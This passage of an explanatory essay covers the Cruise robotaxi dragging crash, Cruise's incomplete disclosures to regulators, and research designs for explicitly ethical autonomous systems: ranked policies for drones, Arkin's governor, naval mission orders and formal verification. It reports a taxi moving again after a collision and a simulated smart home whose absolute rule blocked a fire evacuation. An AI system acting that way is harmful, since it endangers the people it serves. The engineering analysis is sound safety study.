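Pulling over makes sense after many side impacts. If another car scrapes a taxi's door, there is probably nobody underneath, and a taxi that stays in the lane may cause a second crash. Cruise was also under pressure to keep streets clear. In August 2023, about ten of its taxis stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach district and blocked traffic. Koopman thinks complaints about blocked streets may have influenced the design, though the published part of the review does not confirm it.

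As Koopman points out, under the industry's standard a "minimal risk condition" need only be a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Despite the name, the standard does not guarantee that the risk is the lowest available, or that the manoeuvre leading to the stop is safe.

Exponent found no broken hardware and no software fault that could have contributed. The taxi followed its rule for a collision that had not happened. Mars Global Surveyor's safe mode had failed in a similar way after the spacecraft's software misread the state of a solar panel.

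A rule for pulling over after a collision needs a margin for mistakes about where the impact was. Suppose waiting half a minute in a traffic lane carries a 1 in 20,000 chance of a serious injury, and driving off with somebody trapped underneath always causes one (both figures are invented). Pulling over at once is safer only if the chance that somebody is underneath is below 1 in 20,000. The taxi had just braked for an object that its software treated as a person, and had then hit it. The chance that someone was underneath must have been far higher than 1 in 20,000, even if the software assigned a high probability to a side impact.

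### The disclosure failures and the end of the service

On 3 October, Cruise's engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided against it. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case".

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials that day. In the meetings, Cruise played or tried to play the full video and waited for questions, but did not mention the dragging. Internet problems disrupted the video in every meeting except the one with city police and fire officials, who noticed the movement and asked about it. Journalists saw a version that ended before the dragging, and Cruise told them the taxi had stopped completely immediately after the impact.

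California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It complained that Cruise had not disclosed the second movement, which the department had learned of from another agency. Koopman argues that this failure to disclose, more than the crash, forced the company to shut down its service.

On 2 November Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles because they could pull over after a collision when they should have stayed put. Autonomous Vehicle International quotes Cruise as saying it had written a corrected version and installed it on its supervised test fleet. Vogt resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

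Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. Chapman (2024), in *GM’s Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash*, reports a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete reporting. Quinn Emanuel had found no proof that employees set out to mislead regulators. In November 2024, however, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The company agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

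The driverless taxi service never reopened to the public. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding it, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

### Would the proposed alternatives have helped?

Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Stopping Fails* that driverless cars need better options than stopping whenever they are uncertain. Their examples include a robotaxi that stopped near a fatal shooting in Austin in 2026 and obstructed an ambulance. They also list the Cruise crash, attributing the harm to a sudden stop. This example fits their argument poorly because Exponent traces the dragging to the taxi moving again, and the pedestrian would not have been dragged if the taxi had remained stopped.

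Their main proposals would have had little effect on this crash:

| Proposal | Likely effect on 2 October |
|---|---|
| Recognise hand signals from police and traffic controllers | None, because nobody was directing the taxi |
| Follow spoken instructions | None before it moved, though a bystander's shout might have shortened the dragging |
| Use official data on kerbs and road closures | Little, unless the data corrected the lane edge on the taxi's map |
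| Get advice from remote staff | None, unless the taxi waited for it |
| Let a remote person drive | None, unless that person was already watching |

Part of the problem was how little time there was to intervene. Tandon and colleagues cite a system that took about 0.6 seconds to recognise traffic controllers' gestures and was right almost 97% of the time in controlled tests. The Cruise taxi stood still for only 0.05 seconds before moving again. Tandon and colleagues also describe remote assistance as guidance for a car that enters a minimal risk condition, but this taxi did its worst harm before it reached one.

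A more promising idea of theirs is that software should estimate how likely it is to have interpreted a gesture or spoken command correctly before acting on it. Engineers could apply the same test to a car's record of its own collisions. The Cruise taxi had tracked the pedestrian only intermittently, and its laser scanners had detected one leg. A system that took account of these gaps would have had good reason to choose the emergency stop.

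Koopman proposes a simpler rule, that after a collision that may involve a person, the car should stay still until remote staff have looked. This would probably have worked, since staff connected within seconds and at least one of them saw the pedestrian on the bonnet. However, twenty minutes after the crash, Cruise's incident team rated it a "minor" collision, apparently based on what remote staff said, so a person asked only to approve a pull-over might have agreed to it. It would be safer to ask whether anyone could be under the car. If a backlog like the one in San Francisco leaves nobody free to answer, the rule should keep the car where it is by default, even though it blocks the lane.

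## Mission software that ranks ethical rules above goals

A driverless car may have a rule that keeps it still when somebody may be underneath it, even if it then blocks the lane. This rule puts a person's safety above the car's task. Engineers often build such priorities into a machine without stating them. Some researchers want the software to hold an explicit ranking of priorities and apply it in emergencies that nobody has described in advance.

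The concern is that a machine may meet its goal by a harmful route. Suppose a drone has twenty minutes to carry blood to a hospital when a storm closes its planned route and its radio link fails. The quickest way around the storm passes low over a crowded beach. If the software has only a destination and a deadline, it doesn't penalize that route, and no operator can object because the link is down. Designers could forbid low flight over crowds altogether, but if the engine failed above the beach, every way down might be forbidden and the software would still have to choose one.

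Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, call software "explicitly ethical" if it considers right and wrong while it runs. Auto GCAS is only implicitly ethical in this sense, because its designers settled the order of its requirements before they built it. Even explicitly ethical software cannot choose its own standards, so Dennis and Fisher make the people who develop or deploy it responsible for checking its reasoning.

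### Picking the least bad plan

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, describe an agent, meaning a program that makes the high-level decisions, for an uncrewed aircraft. In normal flight the agent follows plans that people have already checked against the rules of the air. It turns to ethics only when it has no plan left or when the plan it has tried is not working:

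1. The agent sends its goal and a list of relevant ethical concerns to a separate planning program.
2. The planner returns new plans, each labelled with the concerns it might violate.
3. The agent compares the labels and carries out the least bad plan.
4. If that plan fails, the agent rules it out and tries the next.

The agent compares plans using an ethical policy that ranks each concern. In the researchers' general policy, avoiding harm to people comes first, followed by animals, the aircraft itself and property. Each phase of flight has a more specific version. The agent first compares the most serious concern that each plan would violate. If these have the same rank, it counts the violations at that rank and then moves down to the next. It ignores how badly a plan violates a concern.

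In one scenario, the aircraft is low on fuel and has three places to land. A higher number means a more serious concern:

| Landing site | What the plan risks (rank) |
|---|---|
| Field with power lines | Damaging critical infrastructure (4), hitting objects on the ground (3), breaking the 500-feet rule on low flying (2), damaging the aircraft (1) |
| Field with people | Hitting people (5), breaking the 500-feet rule (2) |
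| Empty public road | Damaging critical infrastructure (4), breaking the 500-feet rule (2) |

The agent chooses to land on the road. Landing in the field with people is the worst option because it has a rank 5 violation. The worst violation in each of the other two plans is rank 4, but the plan to land near the power lines also has a rank 3 violation.

Adding up the ranks as penalty points would also make the road the first choice, with 6 points against 7 for the field with people and 10 for the power lines. But if a lorry appeared on the road, the field with people would have the lowest total, while the ranking would put the power lines first.

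The policy can also justify breaking a traffic rule. In another scenario, an aircraft approaches head on, and the rules of the air require the agent to turn right. When that fails, the agent breaks the rules and turns left, because the policy ranks a collision as worse than a breach of the rules.

### Arkin's ethical governor

In 2009, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and two colleagues developed an ethical governor that sits between a military drone's decision software and its weapons. The name comes from the device that kept James Watt's steam engine running within safe limits. Dennis and Fisher (2018) note in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* that researchers generally regard Arkin's governor as the first working example of ethical reasoning by a machine.

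When the decision software proposes an attack, the governor responds in four steps:

1. It turns sensor data and mission information into statements, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark".
2. It checks these against prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If any prohibition applies, it blocks the attack.
3. It checks whether the mission's orders require an attack on this kind of target. If not, it blocks the attack.
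4. It searches for the weapon and release point that would disable the target with the least harm to civilians and buildings. If the harm is still too great for the target's military importance, it blocks the attack.

Arkin's team tested this in simulation. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural site. In another, the target was a convoy near a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor chose a release point that spared both buildings but might have killed the people in the taxi. The prohibitions are therefore absolute, but when none applies, the governor weighs civilian deaths against military value.

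A governor suits actions that a machine can safely leave out, such as an attack by a drone that can fly on instead. In some emergencies, every option, including doing nothing, may cause harm. A ranked policy is a better fit there, for example when an aircraft is running out of fuel and has to land somewhere.

### Naval orders that people can test before launch

A navy may send an uncrewed vehicle far beyond reliable radio contact. In *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, Brutzman, Blais and Wu (2020) want commanders to set the vehicle's ethical limits in the mission orders. They argue that algorithms cannot take over human responsibility, so an officer has to understand and approve the whole mission before launch. The US Naval Postgraduate School produced the report with funding from the weapons maker Raytheon.

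The orders divide a mission into phases. Each phase ends in success, failure or an "exception", and each outcome leads to a specified next phase. The researchers added the exception to cover cases such as an actual or imminent breach of an ethical constraint. *Sailor Overboard, 8 Phases* (Brutzman and McGhee, 2019) sets out a rescue mission in which the vehicle launches, goes to the sailor's best known location and searches from there if necessary. An unexpected problem leads to a final state called "Halt and await further orders".

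This simple structure makes testing easier. If a mission has six phases with three outcomes each, and no phase repeats, it can unfold in at most 3⁶ = 729 ways, and a computer can check them all. The school's researchers learned the value of this from two underwater vehicles. Phoenix, in the 1990s, used a more general kind of logic, and they could not always prove its missions correct. For its successor, Aries, they used simpler logic and checked every possible outcome. Phases that repeat, such as a search, also need a stopping condition, like a time limit or a low battery, or the mission might never end.

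Before launch, software checks that the orders follow the required format. Correctly formatted orders can still contradict themselves, so *Ethical Mission Definition and Execution for Maritime Unmanned Systems*, by Brutzman, Davis and colleagues, adds a check of their meaning that looks for contradictions and missing conditions. People then watch the mission in simulation.

In the hardest of the four test missions in the 2020 report, an enemy makes a warship's electronic signals appear to come from a hospital ship. A vehicle that reacted to the signals alone would attack the hospital ship, which would be a war crime. Under the ethical orders, the vehicle must first work out whether the ship is a friend, an enemy or neutral, and a person must authorise any lethal force. The vehicle therefore holds fire, reports the signals and starts to search for the real enemy.

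The report lets people give authorisation before the mission as well as during it, which weakens the protection. A convincing decoy could meet conditions that an officer approved the day before. Requiring permission at the time would close this gap, but it could leave a merchant crew undefended if the link failed during a pirate attack, which is another of the four missions.

### Strict priority or a weighted sum

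The aircraft's policy is a strict priority order, a ranking in which no gain on a lower goal can make up for a loss on a higher one. To define it formally, list the losses that a plan p would cause, starting with the most important goal: L₁(p), L₂(p) and so on. Then plan p is better than plan q if, for some position k,

Lₖ(p) < Lₖ(q), and Lᵢ(p) = Lᵢ(q) for every i < k

In other words, the first difference between the two lists decides. Dictionaries order words the same way, so mathematicians call this a lexicographic order.

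A weighted sum gives each loss a weight and adds them up:

total loss(p) = w₁L₁(p) + w₂L₂(p) + … + wₙLₙ(p)

The software chooses the plan with the lowest total score, so many small gains on lower-priority goals can outweigh a loss on a higher-priority one. The Bristol Robotics Laboratory built small robots that worked this way. They simulated each possible action and scored how close it would bring people to danger, the robot to danger, and the robot to its goal.

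If a plan can only keep or break each rule, suitable weights give the same result as a strict ranking of the rules. With at most nine rules at each rank, weights of 1, 10, 100 and so on always lead to the same choice as the strict ranking. The two methods can choose different plans when harm is a matter of degree.

Suppose a drone's engine fails and it can reach three landing sites. People's safety ranks first, the power supply second and the drone itself third. All the numbers are invented:

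| Site | Chance of injuring someone | Chance of cutting a power line | Chance of losing the drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field under power lines | 1 in 100,000 | 60% | 90% |
| Quiet road | 2 in 100,000 | 5% | 10% |
| Sports ground | 1 in 100 | 0% | 2% |

A strict order chooses the field, because it has the lowest chance of injury. For the weighted sum, let an injury count for 10,000 units, a cut power line for 100 and a lost drone for 10:

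field: 0.00001 × 10,000 + 0.6 × 100 + 0.9 × 10 = 69.1

road: 0.00002 × 10,000 + 0.05 × 100 + 0.1 × 10 = 6.2

sports ground: 0.01 × 10,000 + 0 × 100 + 0.02 × 10 = 100.2

The road scores better on the weighted sum. The field would score better only if an injury counted for more than 6.3 million units, the weight of 63,000 cut power lines.

The aircraft agent's method could give a third answer, because it records only whether a plan risks violating a concern. If the planner labelled every possible harm, all three sites would violate the concern for people. The agent would then pick the sports ground, which has the fewest other violations, even though an injury is a thousand times as likely there as in the field.

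### Small risks and thresholds

The example shows the main objection to strict priority. The software would accept a likely power cut, even to a hospital, to avoid one extra injury per 100,000 landings. With exact probabilities, two plans almost never tie on the top goal, so the lower goals hardly ever affect the choice.

One reply is to ignore any risk below a set threshold. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 for injuries and 20% for the other harms, the road is within every limit, and software following the strict order chooses it. US launch rules also set fixed limits on the risk of casualties. Arkin's governor applies the same idea to evidence. People decide before each mission how certain the software must be of a target's identity.

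Thresholds also have drawbacks. The software treats a site just above the limit as far worse than one just below it. Small risks below the limit also add up over many landings, as they do over many rocket launches.

Ignoring small differences in risk between plans, instead of small risks, can make the software's preferences circular. Suppose it ignores differences in injury risk of less than 1 in 10,000, and sites A, B and C carry risks of 1, 1.7 and 2.4 in 10,000. If C is the cheapest and A the most expensive, the software prefers B to A and C to B, because both differences in risk are below 1 in 10,000. But it prefers A to C, because that difference is 1.4 in 10,000. Ignoring only risks below a fixed limit avoids this problem.

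A weighted sum needs no thresholds, but somebody has to defend each weight, and the result may be harder to explain. Dennis and Fisher worked with Alan Winfield, who had helped to build the Bristol robots, to check one of them formally. According to Dennis and Fisher's 2018 survey, this meant replacing the robot's weighted scores with logical rules that compared how serious each outcome was and whether a person or the robot suffered it. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) says such checks are meant to confirm that a machine breaks rules only for good ethical reasons.

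### What the proofs cover

The usual method for these proofs is model checking. A program explores every state the software can reach and looks for one that breaks a stated requirement. Dennis and colleagues applied it to the scenario with the approaching aircraft. They let the aircraft appear or disappear at any moment and let each plan succeed or fail. They proved four statements, which together mean that whenever the agent chose a plan that violated a concern, every other untried plan violated one at least as serious. Each proof took 21 to 25 seconds and covered 54 states.

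The four statements do not cover the whole ranking. If turning left fails, the agent can return to base or make an emergency landing. Both risk a collision with an aircraft, but the landing also violates two other concerns. The agent rightly returns to base, but all four statements would still hold if it landed. The researchers write that further statements of the same kind could prove that the agent always makes the best choice. But larger proofs take longer. The survey *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) mentions a report that checking four properties of the group's aircraft took four days.

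The proofs also assume that the planner's labels are correct. That held in these scenarios because the researchers wrote a simple planner for each one and set the labels by hand. If a real planner labelled a field empty when someone was asleep in it, the agent could follow its policy perfectly and still kill them. The Cruise taxi did its worst harm in a similar way, by following a rule for a collision that had not happened.

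Arkin's team called it "a major assumption" that a machine could identify targets accurately in war, and the scenarios supplied the necessary information. In 2018, Dennis and Fisher found this to be common, since the systems they surveyed either interpreted evidence in very simple ways or received it ready-made. They proposed separate modules to gather evidence about each ethical concern and report it to a central program that makes the choice. Engineers could then test the evidence and the ranking separately, but the evidence would remain the harder part.

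A proof that software follows its policy does not show that the policy is right. The aircraft paper contains an unintended example, in a scenario where an aircraft's brakes fail on a runway while a crewed aircraft crosses ahead. The text gives a collision with the crewed aircraft the most serious rank, but the printed program numbers the ranks in reverse. Under the paper's definition, the program would keep the aircraft going straight towards the other one. This is probably a misprint, because the researchers report that the agent turned left. Even so, a proof that the agent obeyed the printed policy would not have exposed the mistake.

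Dennis and Fisher therefore recommend a second kind of check, in which people say what should happen in particular situations and the model checker tests whether it always does. In a later version of the landing scenario, they tested every combination of four possible sites and confirmed that the aircraft would use a public road only if no empty field was available.

### The house that would not evacuate

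Dennis and Fisher learned from a simulated smart home that such checks are needed. In a fire at night, the home's software was supposed to turn on the lights and get everyone out. The software followed the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology about actions with both good and bad results. One of the doctrine's conditions is that a bad result must not be the means to a good one.

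The designers had given people's safety a value of +10 and lighting, which uses electricity, a value of −1. Turning on the lights would let people see their way out to safety. The software ruled out the evacuation, despite its total value of +9, because it used a bad result (lighting) as the means to a good one (safety).

The system would have evacuated the house if it had strictly ranked safety above saving electricity, or if it had used a weighted sum. It did not because it had an absolute ban on one kind of action, which applied however small the harm was. The system's developers could not agree on a remedy. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a side effect of the lighting, so that it no longer counts as part of the means of escape.

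### Rules that nobody has compared

A strict order settles conflicts between rules of different rank only if somebody has ranked all the rules. The aircraft agent is designed on the assumption that it is in exactly one known phase of flight at a time. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that if situations overlap, two policies that do not fit together could apply at once. Suppose one policy ranks damage to a school roof as worse than excessive noise, and another ranks a fuel spill in a river as worse than excessive noise. Neither policy ranks the roof damage against the spill.

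A ranking of ethical rules can be a partial order, which ranks some pairs of rules and leaves others unranked. Researchers on driverless cars call a set of rules ordered this way a "rulebook". Leaving a rule about roofs and a rule about rivers unranked is more honest than inventing an order for them. Software can use a partial order to discard any plan that is clearly worse than another, but several plans may remain.

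The software could then refer the choice to a supervisor, as in the request arrangement. Suppose a drone is gliding down from 120 metres at 2 metres per second and must commit to a landing site by 40 metres. It has 40 seconds to get an answer. It should ask only about the plans that remain, describe what each would damage and have a default in case nobody replies. If the engine fails at 50 metres, the drone has only five seconds and will in practice follow the default. Designers can therefore leave the hardest comparisons open only if the supervisor will have enough time to answer.

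### Who chooses the ranking

The aircraft scenarios came from conversations with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. That is a reasonable start for a prototype but a weak basis for decisions about other people's lives. The order of priorities also changes within the paper. The general policy ranks the aircraft above other property, while the brake-failure and low-fuel scenarios rank other property above the aircraft. The second order seems easier to defend, since the people on the ground have not agreed to the risk.

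Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, argue that society, not programmers, should set such priorities. They note, for example, that people in different cultures give different answers about whether a driverless car should put passengers or pedestrians first. They also want a person to make the final decision whenever the stakes are high. In an emergency with no working link, a person can do that only beforehand, by setting the ranking.

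Emergency services already make such choices in their procedures. Longo points out that procedures encode values, for instance by favouring speed over deliberation. An explicit ranking at least lets people read the choice and argue about it. But the smart home case shows that people can read and approve a set of rules and still miss what it implies, so they also need to see what the software would do in particular situations.

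Another option is to learn the priorities from experts. With a system called GenEth, ethicists judge which of two actions is better in a series of cases, and the system derives a general principle from their answers. In one fairly simple study, the principle divided the possible cases into 13 regions, each with its own combination of ethical features. Such a principle can capture finer judgements than a single ranking but is harder to check.

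Nathan Wood rejects the claim, made by some critics, that a machine that makes such choices alone is outside human control. In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2025), he distinguishes systems that extend their users' will from systems to which people hand over their will, and argues that the former stay under human control even when nobody is watching. A ranking that a commander has written and understood fits his description of the former well, but the argument is much weaker if the commander has merely signed it.

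### Recent work and field tests

Recent research has mostly refined the methods of proof. Ghosh and Smith (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, sort actions into obligatory, permissible and forbidden, and use model checking on a prototype. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation of Risk-Based Ethical Decision Making Models* (2025) adds fuzzy methods, which treat risk as a matter of degree. This could help with the aircraft agent's all-or-nothing labels. The approach represents decisions as Petri nets, mathematical diagrams that computers can analyse step by step.

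DARPA's ASIMOV programme is funding work to create benchmarks for how well autonomous systems handle ethically difficult military situations, according to ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025). Benchmarks could test a whole system, including its perception, which the proofs leave out. However, they can cover only a sample of situations, while a model checker covers every state in its model.

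Language models could take over the part that Dennis and colleagues wrote by hand. Claude, for example, planned usable routes for the Perseverance rover, although engineers checked them before the rover moved. A language model could also read each plan and label the concerns it might violate. The agent could then handle emergencies for which nobody had written a planner, which was the original aim. But a proof about the ranking would not cover the labels, and a wrong label could cause the agent to rank the worst plan first. In an emergency, engineers would have no time to check the model's output as they did for the rover.

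None of the three designs has a published field test of its ethical rules. The aircraft agent ran with hand-written planners, and Arkin's governor ran in a simulator. Phoenix and Aries went to sea, but without ethical constraints that applied during the mission. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, which covers the Naval Postgraduate School's newer work, describes tests and simulations, with field experiments still to come. The Bristol robots came closest to a field test because they were physical machines that had to keep people out of danger, but they relied on simplified assumptions about how people would move.
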